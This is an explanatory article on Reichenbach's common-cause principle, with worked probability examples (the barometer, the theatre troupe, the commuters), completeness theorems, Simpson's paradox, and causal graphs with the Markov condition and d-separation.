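# Reichenbach's common-cause principle: how causal structure correlates variables that do not act on each other

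## Correlation, causal graphs and Reichenbach's claim

According to Reichenbach's common-cause principle, if two kinds of event happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event causes both and accounts for the correlation. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed the principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Statisticians who infer causes from data rely on a principle derived from it. Quantum mechanics has posed problems for Reichenbach's principle since the 1960s.

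Two geysers about a mile apart erupt at irregular intervals, but usually at almost exactly the same time. The natural guess is that this isn't luck, and that both draw on one reservoir of hot water where something happens before each double eruption. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives this form of Reichenbach's example. Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes another of his examples, in which both lamps in a room go out suddenly and one looks for a burned-out fuse before supposing that two bulbs failed in the same second.

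The lamps go out together once, whereas the geysers erupt together repeatedly. This matters because correlation concerns how often things happen. The principle lets us infer a recurring kind of cause from a recurring pattern, but it leaves open whether two bulbs failed by coincidence on a particular evening.

### The barometer and the storm

A falling barometer is often followed by a storm. The example goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses it as the first illustration of the principle. Some invented numbers make the vocabulary easier to follow. Suppose that in the long run, out of every hundred days, things go like this:

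| | Days | Barometer falls | Storm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure drops | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Air pressure holds | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All days | 100 | 20 | 10 | 8 |

Two events are **independent** when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, and **correlated** when it is not. The barometer falls with probability 0.2 and a storm comes with probability 0.1, so if they were independent, both would happen on 2 days in 100. Both actually happen on 8 days in 100, so they are correlated.

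The **covariance** of two events is the size of that failure, p(A and B) − p(A)p(B), which here is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the **correlation coefficient**, which runs from −1 to 1. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 for the barometer and 0.3 for the storm, so the coefficient is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5.

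Reichenbach stated his principle only for positive correlations. *The most likely common cause* (2023) finds this restriction unclear, since negative correlations need explaining too. But the restriction excludes little because, as Hofer-Szabó points out, a negative correlation between two events is a positive correlation between one of them and the absence of the other. In the table, a falling barometer and a dry day coincide on 12 days in 100, whereas independence would give 18, so their covariance is −0.06.

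Quantities that come in degrees, such as temperatures or sales, need a more general definition of correlation. The covariance of two such quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Suppose half of all days are hot, with 300 ice creams sold and 12 sunburns, and half are cool, with 100 ice creams sold and 4 sunburns. The means are 200 and 8. The deviations are +100 and +4 on a hot day and −100 and −4 on a cool day. Their product is 400 on both, so the covariance is 400. Counting ice creams by the hundred would reduce the covariance to 4 but leave the correlation coefficient at 1.

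For such quantities, a coefficient of zero does not guarantee independence. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be its square. Their covariance is zero, yet X completely determines Y. Two events, by contrast, have zero covariance only if they are independent.

**Conditional probability** is the probability of one event among the cases where another occurs: p(A | B) = p(A and B) / p(B). The probability of a storm given that the barometer falls is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4, four times the overall probability of a storm. Given a storm, the probability that the barometer fell is 0.8, also four times its overall probability. Unlike causation, correlation always runs both ways. Pienaar, in *Causality in the Quantum World*, gives the example of cars and air pollution. One can infer more of either from more of the other, but polluting the air by building factories will not put more cars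 on the road.

The barometer and the storm both respond to a drop in air pressure, and neither causes the other. Forcing the mercury down by hand on a fine morning would not bring a storm, and the storm comes too late to have moved the mercury. In the table, the pressure drops on 20 days, and the barometer falls on 16 of them and sticks on 4. Storms follow on 8 of the 16 and 2 of the 4, which is half in both cases. On the other 80 days, the barometer falls 4 times through some fault, and no storm comes whether it falls or not. Once we know whether the pressure dropped, the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm.

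In Reichenbach's terminology, C **screens off** A from B when A and B are independent given C, that is, when p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) p(B | C). Equivalently, p(A | B and C) = p(A | C), so someone who already knows C learns nothing more about A from B. In the barometer case, both the pressure drop and its absence screen off the instrument's reading from the weather.

### Drawing the causes

A causal graph is a diagram of which things act on which. Each variable is a **node**, and an **arrow** runs from each direct cause to its effect. For the barometer, with flooded streets added as a consequence of the storm, the graph is

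barometer ← pressure → storm → flood

Pressure is a **parent** of the barometer reading and of the storm, because an arrow leads directly from pressure to each. The flood is a **descendant** of both the storm and the pressure, because following the arrows forwards from either leads to the flood. Pressure is not a parent of the flood, because in this graph it affects the flood only through the storm.

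Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which variables the graph includes. If we add a node for rising air between pressure and storm, pressure is no longer a parent of storm, even though the weather itself hasn't changed.

A **path** is any route along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. One path goes from the barometer backwards along one arrow to the pressure, then forwards along two to the flood, even though the barometer has no descendants. A common cause of two variables is a node that has both among its descendants, so the pressure is a common cause of the barometer reading and the flood, just as it is of the reading and the storm.

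A missing arrow is also a causal claim. A graph with no arrow from barometer to storm implies that tampering with the barometer would not change the weather.

### Where the principle comes from

Reichenbach died in 1953 before finishing *The Direction of Time*. His wife Maria edited the manuscript, and it appeared in 1956. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, calls its arguments "a pastiche", as though someone had assembled them from notes of different periods. He also finds the principle used, but not named, in Reichenbach's earlier *Experience and Prediction* (1938).

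Reichenbach wanted to define causation through probabilities, and then to define the order of time through causation, so that the difference between past and future would rest on statistical patterns among everyday, large-scale events. The common-cause principle was one step in this project, and most of its later users have adopted the principle without the rest of the project.

Bertrand Russell had a similar thought a few years earlier. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he wrote that when a group of complex events share a structure, they probably have a "common causal ancestor". His example was a group of middle-aged women in different parts of the country who married, insured their lives in favour of their husbands, and died mysteriously in the bath. The common origin was a Mr Smith, who was hanged. Hofer-Szabó tentatively suggests the passage as a possible source for Reichenbach. Russell's version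 is about similarity of structure and lacks the probabilistic test that Reichenbach added.

Reichenbach's best-known sentence on the matter is "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." Taken literally, this rules out the possibility that one event simply caused the other. Glymour adopts the usual reading, that if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they share a common cause, and remarks that Reichenbach intended this but did not write it.

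### Three claims under one name

The principle in its usual form contains at least three claims, and an argument against one of them may leave the others standing.

The first claim is that every correlation has a causal explanation, which Rédei (2005), in *Common Cause Principle*, sums up as "No correlation without causation." The best argument for it uses the contrapositive, that two things with no causal connection should not be correlated. Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, point out that much scientific practice relies on this. Without it, nobody could treat one team's result as an independent confirmation of another's. That gives us more reason to want the claim to be true than to think it holds without exception, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen has argued that some correlations need no causal explanation.

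The principle also limits the explanation to a direct link or a common cause. Cavalcanti and Lal (2013), in *On modifications of Reichenbach's principle of common cause in light of Bell's theorem*, imagine a rare virus that breaks out in Australia and Brazil at once. Either a traveller carried it from Australia to Brazil or from Brazil to Australia, or two travellers caught it from some contact in a third country. Allen and colleagues list five arrangements instead of these three, because a direct link in either direction can exist alongside a common cause. The links may also run through intermediate steps.

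Someone who accepts that every correlation has a causal explanation could still think this list too short, because it omits selection on a common effect. If an investigator looks only at cases selected according to a common effect of two variables, the variables can be correlated among those cases even though neither acts on the other and nothing acts on both.

The remaining claim is that the common cause screens off the correlation. Allen and colleagues restrict this claim to correlations due purely to common causes, and they require the *complete* common cause, meaning everything that acts on both variables. If part of the common cause is left out, some correlation can remain. For example, sunshine increases both ice-cream sales and sunburn, but if school holidays also increase both slightly, the two will still be correlated among equally sunny days. Reichenbach also required the cause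 to raise the probability of each effect. *The most likely common cause* treats this as a separate matter, concerning what it is for one event to cause another rather than what explains a correlation.

Most writers divide the principle in two, grouping the first two claims and treating screening off separately. San Pedro and Suárez (2008), in *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism*, call the two halves the Postulate (that common causes exist) and the Criterion (that they meet Reichenbach's probabilistic conditions). They hold that the two are logically independent, since a common cause might fail to screen off its effects, and an event might screen off a correlation without causing anything.

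San Pedro and Suárez complain that van Fraassen, having found cases where the Criterion fails, seems to reject the Postulate too. They are right that this step needs its own argument. Cavalcanti and Lal use the same distinction between Postulate and Criterion to sort responses to the quantum experiments. Some people give up the demand for a common cause, while others keep it and give up screening off.

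The principle, which Rédei calls "a pure existence claim", is also harder to refute than it looks. The common cause need not be among the events anyone has measured or even described, so a failed search is weak evidence against the principle unless there is some independent limit on where the cause could be or what it could be like.

### Patterns in a sample, and a recipe with a history

All of this concerns probabilities, which people can't observe directly and have to estimate from samples. The standard picture is an urn with a certain proportion of black balls. Someone draws from it repeatedly and uses the frequency of black balls drawn to estimate the proportion in the urn. The estimate can go wrong in two different ways.

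Chance alone can produce a correlation in a sample. Suppose two fair coins are tossed side by side ten times and each lands heads five times. The sample would show no association only if both coins landed heads together on exactly two and a half tosses. That is impossible, so some association must appear even though the coins are independent. A misleadingly large association becomes less likely as the number of tosses increases.

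More data may not fix the other fault. The urn method normally assumes that one draw does not affect the next and that the contents of the urn stay the same. Yearly records often violate these assumptions, because a quantity that was high last year tends to be high this year too. Two such records can rise together for centuries with nothing connecting them. The economist Kevin Hoover, whom Hofer-Szabó quotes, describes them as "associated but not correlated" in the sense that the principle requires. If Hoover is right, such a pattern is not a counterexample to Reichenbach, because there is no underlying correlation.

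Two things can also share an origin without being correlated. The British eat fish and chips and the Japanese eat tempura, both of which are seafood fried in batter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces both dishes to *mu'affar*, which Moors in the Iberian Peninsula were making in the thirteenth century and which their Jewish and Christian neighbours adopted. In the sixteenth century, Sephardic Jews fleeing persecution brought the recipe to Britain, and Portuguese traders took it to Japan.

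It seems fair to call *mu'affar* the common cause of the two dishes, but this is not an instance of Reichenbach's principle, because the example involves no probabilities. Each nation has one dish, so there is no series of cases in which British and Japanese frying could coincide more often than they would if they were independent. A probabilistic model of how foods spread around the world might supply such a series. Without that model, the dishes have a resemblance and a history that explains it, but there is no correlation for a common cause to screen off.

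Languages also descend from common ancestors, but they come with long lists of words that one can count. English words that begin with *f* often have Spanish counterparts that begin with *p*, as in *foot* and *pie*, *fish* and *pez*, and *father* and *padre*. Across a whole word list, the two initial sounds are paired more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The common cause is a single consonant in Proto-Indo-European, from which both languages descend. Corresponding sounds do not have to be alike. Latin *du-* regularly corresponds to Armenian *erk-*, as in *duo* and *erku* ("two"), and linguists count this as evidence of common descent too.

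## How one common cause correlates two effects

Reichenbach set four conditions that an earlier event C must meet before it accounts for a correlation between two later events A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them in this form, with "not-C" here standing for the absence of C:

- p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) p(B | C)
- p(A and B | not-C) = p(A | not-C) p(B | not-C)
- p(A | C) > p(A | not-C)
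- p(B | C) > p(B | not-C)

The equations require C to screen off A from B, both when C happens and when it doesn't. The inequalities require C to make each effect more likely. Reichenbach called three events that meet all four conditions a **conjunctive fork**.

### From the conditions to the correlation

Here c is the probability of C, a is the difference that C makes to the probability of A, p(A | C) − p(A | not-C), and b is the corresponding difference for B. The overall probability of A is the average of p(A | C) and p(A | not-C), weighted by c and 1 − c. So p(A | C) is (1 − c)a above the overall probability, and p(A | not-C) is ca below it. The same holds for B, with b in place of a.

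Among the cases with C, A and B are independent, and among the cases without C they are independent too. All of their covariance therefore comes from the way their probabilities rise and fall together between the two kinds of case. The average product of these shifts is

c × (1 − c)a × (1 − c)b + (1 − c) × ca × cb = c(1 − c)ab

or, written out,

covariance = p(C)(1 − p(C)) × [p(A | C) − p(A | not-C)] × [p(B | C) − p(B | not-C)].

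For the barometer and the storm, this gives a covariance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.06, which matches the value calculated directly from the table of days.

The covariance is zero if C makes no difference to one of the effects, or if C always happens or never does. It is largest, at 0.25, when C happens half the time and A and B happen exactly when C does. A rare cause produces a small covariance however reliable it is, but the correlation coefficient can still be high. If C happens once in a thousand cases, and A and B happen exactly when C does, the covariance is about 0.001 and the coefficient is 1.

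In a conjunctive fork, the correlation coefficient between the two effects is the product of each effect's coefficient with the cause. The pressure drop has a coefficient of 0.75 with the barometer and 0.67 with the storm, so the coefficient between the barometer and the storm is 0.5. The two effects are therefore never more strongly correlated with each other than either is with the cause.

Making both effects more likely is not enough for C to correlate them positively. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó point out in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* that the correlation may not follow even if C guarantees both A and B. Suppose C happens one time in ten and always causes both, while without C exactly one of A and B happens, each equally often. A and B then each have a probability of 0.55 and happen together with a probability of 0.1, far below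 the 0.30 expected if they were independent.

The inequalities matter less than the equations, because they only settle whether to call C or its absence the cause. As *The most likely common cause* notes, if A and B are positively correlated and both C and its absence screen them off, then C must either raise the probabilities of both or lower them both. If C lowers them, its absence raises them.

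### The theatre troupe

One of Reichenbach's examples is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady each sometimes fall seriously ill. They tend to fall ill on the same night because they usually eat together and restaurants sometimes serve them tainted food. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted with probability 0.1. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not.

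Over 1,000 nights, the food is tainted on 100. Both actors are ill on 64 of those nights (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and on 9 of the other 900 (0.1 × 0.1 × 900), which makes 73 nights, or a probability of 0.073. Each actor is ill on 170 nights, so if their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 29 nights (0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289). The covariance is 0.073 − 0.0289 = 0.0441, which matches the formula (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7). The correlation coefficient is about 0.31.

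Suppose both actors are ill tonight. Of the 73 such nights in 1,000, the food was tainted on 64, so the probability that it was tainted tonight is 64/73, or about 0.877. On the other 9 nights, the two fell ill separately. As with the two lamps, the correlation is evidence of a general kind of cause but does not show what happened on a particular night.

If each actor instead fell ill on 30% of the nights with good food, tainted food would still correlate their illnesses, with a covariance of 0.0225. But both would be ill on 145 nights in 1,000, and the food would be tainted on only 64 of those. Anyone who blamed the restaurant whenever both leads were missing would be wrong on most of those nights, even though tainted food does make joint absences more likely.

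### Two commuters and a cause with several values

In Reichenbach's conditions, C is something that either happens or doesn't. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses two unrelated commuters to show that this is too narrow. Harry and Johnny both normally take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Each sometimes waits for the next train if the 8 a.m. is full or has no dining car, and is very likely to wait if it is full and has no dining car. Whether Harry takes the 8 a.m. is therefore correlated with whether Johnny does.

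Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the train is full on half of all days and, independently, lacks a dining car on half. Given these conditions, each man independently takes the train with probability 0.9 if neither problem occurs, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if both do. Each then takes the train on 50% of days and both take it on 33%, so the covariance is 0.08. The covariance is 0.04 among days when the train is full, and the same among days when it isn't. Crowding therefore accounts for half of the covariance, and the rest disappears only when we also know whether there is a dining car.

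There are four kinds of day here, and no way of sorting them into two groups removes the correlation, because at least one group always mixes days when both men are more likely to travel with days when both are less likely to.

The usual remedy is to let the common cause be a variable with several values and to require each value to screen off the effects. The values can be the four kinds of day or the number of things wrong with the train (0, 1 or 2). Philosophers call such a set of mutually exclusive events that together cover every case a **common cause system**. *Distinguishing Causality Principles* (2012) introduces it as a set of partial common causes behind a single correlation. *Reichenbachian common cause systems of size 3 in general probability theories* (2017) studies systems with three members, like the one formed by the three possible numbers of train faults.

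The formula extends to such causes. Each value of the cause gives a probability for A and a probability for B, and the covariance of A and B is the covariance of these two probabilities across the values. On the four kinds of day, each commuter's probability of taking the train differs from its average by +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. These deviations are the same for both men, so their average product is 0.08, as before.

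A cause with two values that makes a difference to both effects always correlates them, but a cause with three values may not. Suppose the three values are equally likely and the probability of A under them is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while the probability of B is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The cause affects both A and B, yet their covariance is zero. Reichenbach's two inequalities also have no single obvious replacement for causes with more than two values, because "more likely with the cause than without it" no longer describes one comparison.

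### Working backwards from the correlation

In practice, people usually know the correlation and want to find the cause. A conjunctive fork involves five numbers: the probability of C, and the probability of each effect with C and without it. Data on A and B alone supply only three numbers, p(A), p(B) and p(A and B), which leaves two free. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues show that p(A | C) can take any value from p(A | B) up to 1, and p(B | C) any value from p(B | A) up to 1. Choosing these two values determines the fork's other three numbers.

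Each row of the following table describes a possible cause of the actors' illnesses. In every row, up to rounding, each actor is ill with probability 0.17 and both are ill with probability 0.073.

| Probability of the cause | Sickness rate with it | Sickness rate without it | Probability that it was present when both are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
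| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.065 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |

Tainted food is in the second row. If the troupe instead played one night in five in draughty theatres, and each actor fell ill on 59% of those nights and 6.5% of the others, the record of illnesses would look the same as with tainted food. As long as the record showed only who was ill, more nights would not help to tell the two causes apart. The candidate causes also differ in how confidently one can blame them on a night when both actors are ill.

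The leading man's illness itself meets all four conditions when put in the place of C. It screens off the two illnesses trivially, because someone who knows whether he is ill learns nothing about his illness from hers. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues therefore reserve the term "proper" common cause for events that differ from both effects by more than an event of probability zero. In *Common causes for quantum identical particles*, Hovhannisyan, Weigert and Allahverdyan (2026) rule out the trivial candidates on the ground that nothing causes itself.

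These exclusions cover only the most blatant cases. *Distinguishing Causality Principles* points out that the four conditions do not require C to act on A or B.

### Adding a cause to any correlation

Whether a correlation has a common cause that meets the four conditions depends on which events we include. A record of who was ill on which night contains only the two illnesses and their combinations, and none of these is a proper common cause. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved that we can always enlarge the collection to include a proper common cause.

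Their construction takes each kind of night and divides its probability into a share with C and a share without. To add tainted food to the actors' record, the division is:

| | Total | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ill | 0.073 | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| Only the leading man ill | 0.097 | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Only the leading lady ill | 0.097 | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Neither ill | 0.733 | 0.004 | 0.729 |

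The totals are unchanged, and C now meets all four conditions. Different shares would have produced any other candidate. One can repeat the procedure for any finite number of other correlations without disturbing the causes already added.

A **probability space** is a collection of events together with their probabilities. It is **common cause complete** if every positively correlated pair of events in it has a proper common cause that is also in the space. An **atom** is an event with positive probability that has no part with a smaller positive probability. Gyenis and Rédei proved in 2011 that a classical probability space containing any positive correlation is common cause complete exactly when it has at most one atom. Kitajima and Rédei proved the same for the probability spaces of quantum theory in *Characterizing common cause closedness of quantum probability theories* (2015).

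A die shows how atoms can prevent two correlated events from having a common cause distinct from both. Let A be a throw of one or two, and B a throw of one. They are correlated, because every throw of one is a throw of one or two. When one event contains another, Reichenbach's conditions require any common cause to lie between them. Apart from events of probability zero, it must include every throw of one and can include only ones and twos. But the faces of the die are atoms, so the only events that qualify are A and B themselves.

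If we toss a coin along with the die, we can divide the throws of two into those with heads and those with tails. The event "a one, or a two with heads" lies strictly between B and A and meets all four conditions, but it does not cause the die to show a one.

If probability is length along a line, there are no atoms. One can cut events to any size and so can always assemble a C with the right share of each combination of A and B. Every classical probability space fits inside some space without atoms, so every classical space can be extended to a complete one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gyenis and Rédei as well as Marczyk and Wroński (2015) for this result.

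Earlier constructions of complete spaces assumed uncountably many events, but Burešová (2025), in *A Countable Boolean Algebra That Is Reichenbach's Common Cause Complete*, built one with only as many events as there are whole numbers. (A Boolean algebra is a collection of events closed under "and", "or" and "not".) A finite collection is complete only if it contains no positive correlations.

Burešová's events are finite unions of intervals between 0 and 1 whose endpoints are fractions, and the probability of an event is its length. For correlated events A and B, she places C inside "A and B" and gives it the probability

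[p(A and B) − p(A)p(B)] / [1 + p(A and B) − p(A) − p(B)].

For the troupe this comes to 0.06, which matches the cause in the first row of the table of candidates, the one that always makes both actors ill. If the lengths of A, B and "A and B" are fractions, so is the result, so the collection already contains a C of the right length. If one event contains the other, the formula gives the smaller of the two, but any event of intermediate size between them also works, as with the die. Burešová also replaced a faulty proof in a 2013 book by Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó, which was meant to show that a C of this size always fits inside "A and B".

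### Why the bare principle can't fail

A failed search for a common cause is weak evidence against the principle, because the cause may be an event that nobody has described. For classical probabilities, the theorems show that a defender of the principle can always give this reply without contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle is not falsifiable if it requires only the four conditions. It can be tested only if the cause must meet further requirements, such as explaining several correlations at once. Physicists add this requirement when they test the principle by measuring entangled particles.

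However, the theorems are not evidence that the hidden causes exist, because the construction is pure arithmetic and works for positive correlations of any origin. For example, a light switch and a lamp are correlated because the switch turns on the lamp, but dividing up the probabilities provides a formal common cause for them too.

According to the encyclopedia, an extension of this kind could support the principle only if the enlarged space belonged to an empirically confirmed theory. Kitajima and Rédei propose checking whether our best-confirmed theories contain common causes for the correlations they predict, instead of trying to prove or refute the principle. That seems the right approach, though a theory could still pass with events like "a one, or a two with heads". *Reichenbach's Paradise* (2014) distinguishes several versions of the principle and holds that whether they are false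 is still an open question.

### Choosing among the candidates

The best way to choose between tainted food and draughty theatres is to inspect the kitchens and the theatres. When nobody can observe the cause, the choice requires either prior knowledge or a rule for picking one candidate cause. Armen Allahverdyan of the Alikhanyan National Laboratory in Yerevan and several co-authors have worked on such rules.

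Statisticians often choose the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, but this method cannot decide between the candidate causes here because they all make the data equally probable. *The most likely common cause* modifies the method. In practice, the modified method comes close to choosing the candidate with the greatest joint entropy for A, B and C, where entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It assumes that a common cause exists and that we know how many values it has.

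The paper applies the method to Reichenbach's geysers. Both are active at once with probability 0.1, each is active alone with probability 0.01, and neither is active with probability 0.88. The resulting common cause is present with probability 0.113, and each geyser is active with probability 0.94 when it is present and 0.004 when it is absent. The authors conclude that rare correlated events most likely have a rare cause that almost guarantees them.

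In the troupe example, two rules for choosing a common cause each select one that fits the data perfectly but is wrong. The food was actually tainted on 10% of nights. Maximum entropy selects a cause present on about 34% of nights, when each actor has about a 0.46 probability of illness, compared with about 0.02 on other nights. A competing rule, which minimises the entropy of the cause itself, selects a cause that is present on 6% of nights and always makes both actors ill.

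*The most likely common cause* objects that minimizing entropy makes some effects certain and others chancy, which only prior information could justify. But maximizing entropy needs a justification too, since real causes don't have to be as spread out as the data allow. The paper also describes its result more modestly, as a reference point for causal inference, and that claim is easier to accept.

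Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, look for common causes that screen off a correlation only approximately. Nonnegative matrix factorisation compresses data by approximating a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. If the large table contains joint probabilities, the method approximates it as a sum of parts. Within each part the row and column are independent, just as two effects are independent given their common cause.

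The authors treat a collection of pictures as such a table, with a row for each pixel and a column for each picture, and treat brightness as probability. The values of the common cause are "basis images", which combine in different proportions to form the pictures.

An exact common cause generally predicts each effect better than the other effect does. For example, the leading lady's illness raises the probability of the leading man's to 0.43, whereas tainted food raises it to 0.8. The authors use this fact to decide how many values the cause should have. They look for the smallest number of basis images such that, for every pixel in every picture, one basis image is at least as bright as the picture at that pixel and another is at least as dim.

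For 256 simple drawings of a figure with four movable limbs, that number was 14, although an exact factorisation needs 17. For 400 photographs of 40 people's faces, it was 26. With about this many basis images, the method found nearly the same ones despite added noise and different starting points, so in practice the choice among candidates became much less arbitrary. But a basis image of a face, however stable, is a pattern that the photographs share, and it did not cause any of them.

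Sometimes the choice is unnecessary because all the candidates lead to the same answer. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, look for such an answer in **Simpson's paradox**, where an association in a whole population reverses within each subgroup. In a survey that followed women for 20 years, 22% of the smokers and 25% of the non-smokers died, yet within each of two age groups the smokers died more often.

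If an unobserved common cause has two values and screens off age from smoking and survival taken together, then smoking and death are provably associated in the same direction at each value of the cause as within the age groups. This holds for any such cause, so we can know the direction without identifying the cause. If the cause has three values, the association can go either way.

Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan also apply the theorem to deaths from COVID-19. Overall, 7.6% of patients in the Italian data died, compared with 6.1% in the Chinese data, but the Chinese rate was higher within each of two age groups. Earlier researchers had concluded that Italy did worse. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan suggest the quality of healthcare as a common cause, and conclude that if this cause has two values, China did worse.

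The theorem is sound, but its assumptions fit these examples badly. Healthcare has more than two grades. For smoking, the proposed common cause is genetic factors, which would have to make age irrelevant to survival. But among women with the same genes, a seventy-year-old is much more likely than a thirty-year-old to die within twenty years.

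## Which arrangements of arrows carry correlation

Two arrows can join three variables in a row in three ways. In a chain, both arrows point in the same direction, as in X → M → Y. In a common-cause pattern, they point outwards from the middle, as in X ← M → Y. If they point inwards, as in X → M ← Y, the middle variable is a **collider**, a common effect of the other two.

The barometer graph contains a common cause (barometer ← pressure → storm) and a chain (pressure → storm → flood). A drop in pressure makes a storm more likely and a storm makes a flood more likely, so pressure and flooding are correlated. But once we know whether there was a storm, knowing the pressure doesn't help us predict the flood any better. The storm screens off the pressure from the flood, just as the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm.

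Colliders work the other way round. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* explains them with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A sprinkler turns on at random, so it is independent of rain. Both make the grass wet. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained, so the sprinkler and the rain are correlated among the occasions when the grass is wet.

| Pattern | Are X and Y correlated? | Are they correlated given M? |
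|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | Yes | No |
| X ← M → Y | Yes | No |
| X → M ← Y | No | Yes |

Every "no" in the table holds whatever the probabilities are, but each "yes" has exceptions, such as the three-valued cause that affects two events and still leaves them independent.

### The causal Markov condition

The **causal Markov condition** extends these rules to graphs of any size in which no sequence of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. In its screening-off form, the condition is that each variable, given its parents, is independent of every variable that is not its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin with the first version, in 1984.

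A larger graph for the theatre troupe shows what this involves. Suppose that a broken fridge at the restaurant can taint the food. On some days the leading lady also works a shift at a second job. The shift tires her, so she falls ill more easily, and it sometimes overruns, so she can miss the show even when she is well. The arrows are:

- broken fridge → tainted food
- tainted food → leading man ill
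- tainted food → leading lady ill
- shift → leading lady ill
- shift → leading lady absent
- leading lady ill → leading lady absent

The shape of this graph comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). The parents of the leading lady's absence are her illness and her shift. The condition implies that, given both, her absence is independent of the fridge, the food and the leading man's health.

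In its factorised form, the condition says that the joint probability of all the variables is the product of the probability of each given its parents. For the troupe, this is

p(fridge) × p(shift) × p(food | fridge) × p(man ill | food) × p(lady ill | food, shift) × p(lady absent | lady ill, shift).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives this from the screening-off form. We first list the variables so that causes come before their effects. The rules of probability let us write any joint probability as a product in which each variable is conditional on everything earlier in the list. The variables listed before a given variable include all of its parents and none of its effects, so by the screening-off form we can delete all of its conditions except the parents.

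If each of the six variables has two values, an arbitrary joint distribution takes 63 numbers to specify, but one that fits this graph takes only 14.

### Checking the paths

Neither form immediately settles whether, say, the leading man's illness is correlated with the leading lady's shift. For this there is a third form of the condition, which uses a procedure called **d-separation**. To find out whether two variables are independent when we hold certain others fixed:

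1. List every path between the two variables.
2. Look for a variable that blocks each path. A variable that is not a collider on the path blocks it if we hold that variable fixed. A collider blocks it unless we hold fixed the collider or one of its descendants.
3. If every path has at least one variable that blocks it, the two variables are independent given what we hold fixed.

Two paths connect the leading man's illness with the shift:

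- man ill ← food → lady ill ← shift
- man ill ← food → lady ill → lady absent ← shift

If we hold nothing fixed, the leading lady's illness blocks the shorter path and her absence blocks the longer one, because each is a collider on the path it blocks. The man's illness and the shift are therefore independent.

Looking only at the nights when the leading lady is ill opens the shorter path. On those nights, if she did not work a shift, her illness is more likely to be due to the food, so the leading man is more likely to be ill too. Holding her absence fixed instead opens both paths, because her absence is a collider on one and a descendant of the collider on the other. Holding the food fixed as well blocks both paths.

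The leading man's illness and the leading lady's absence are a harder case. Their paths are:

- man ill ← food → lady ill → lady absent
- man ill ← food → lady ill ← shift → lady absent

The shorter path has no collider, so his illness and her attendance are correlated. Holding her illness fixed does not screen them off, even though the food affects her attendance only by making her ill. It blocks the shorter path but opens the longer one, where her illness is a collider. If she is ill and he is well, the food was probably fine, which makes it more likely that she worked a shift and so more likely that she is absent.

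Holding both her illness and her shift fixed blocks both paths, and so does holding the food fixed. Statisticians who adjust for every variable they can measure may therefore create correlations as well as remove them.

### From the Markov condition to Reichenbach's principle

Suppose X and Y are correlated and neither causes the other. The causal Markov condition then implies that at least one path between them is open when we hold nothing fixed, so that path contains no collider.

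If the first arrow on that path points away from X, every later arrow must also point towards Y, because an arrow pointing back would create a collider. X would then cause Y, which we have ruled out, so the first arrow must point into X. The arrows cannot all point towards X, because Y would then cause X, which we have also ruled out. At some variable, the arrows must therefore switch to pointing towards Y, and after that they cannot switch back without creating a collider. That variable has both X and Y among its descendants, so it is a common cause.

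The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the set of all common causes of X and Y screens them off. Holding a common cause fixed blocks the paths that fork at it, but it may be a collider on another path. Its neighbors on that path are then its parents, which makes them causes of both X and Y too. They therefore belong to the set, and holding them fixed blocks the path.

Reichenbach's principle, generalized to any number of common causes, therefore follows from the causal Markov condition. This does not prove the principle, since anyone who doubts the principle can also doubt the condition.

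### Telling the patterns apart

A chain and a common cause imply the same independences. In both, the end variables are correlated until we hold the middle one fixed. The joint probability factorises as p(X) p(M | X) p(Y | M) for the chain X → M → Y, and as p(M) p(X | M) p(Y | M) for the common cause X ← M → Y. These are equal because p(X) p(M | X) and p(M) p(X | M) are both the joint probability of X and M. Any set of probabilities that fits the chain therefore also fits the common cause and the reversed chain X ← M ← Y.

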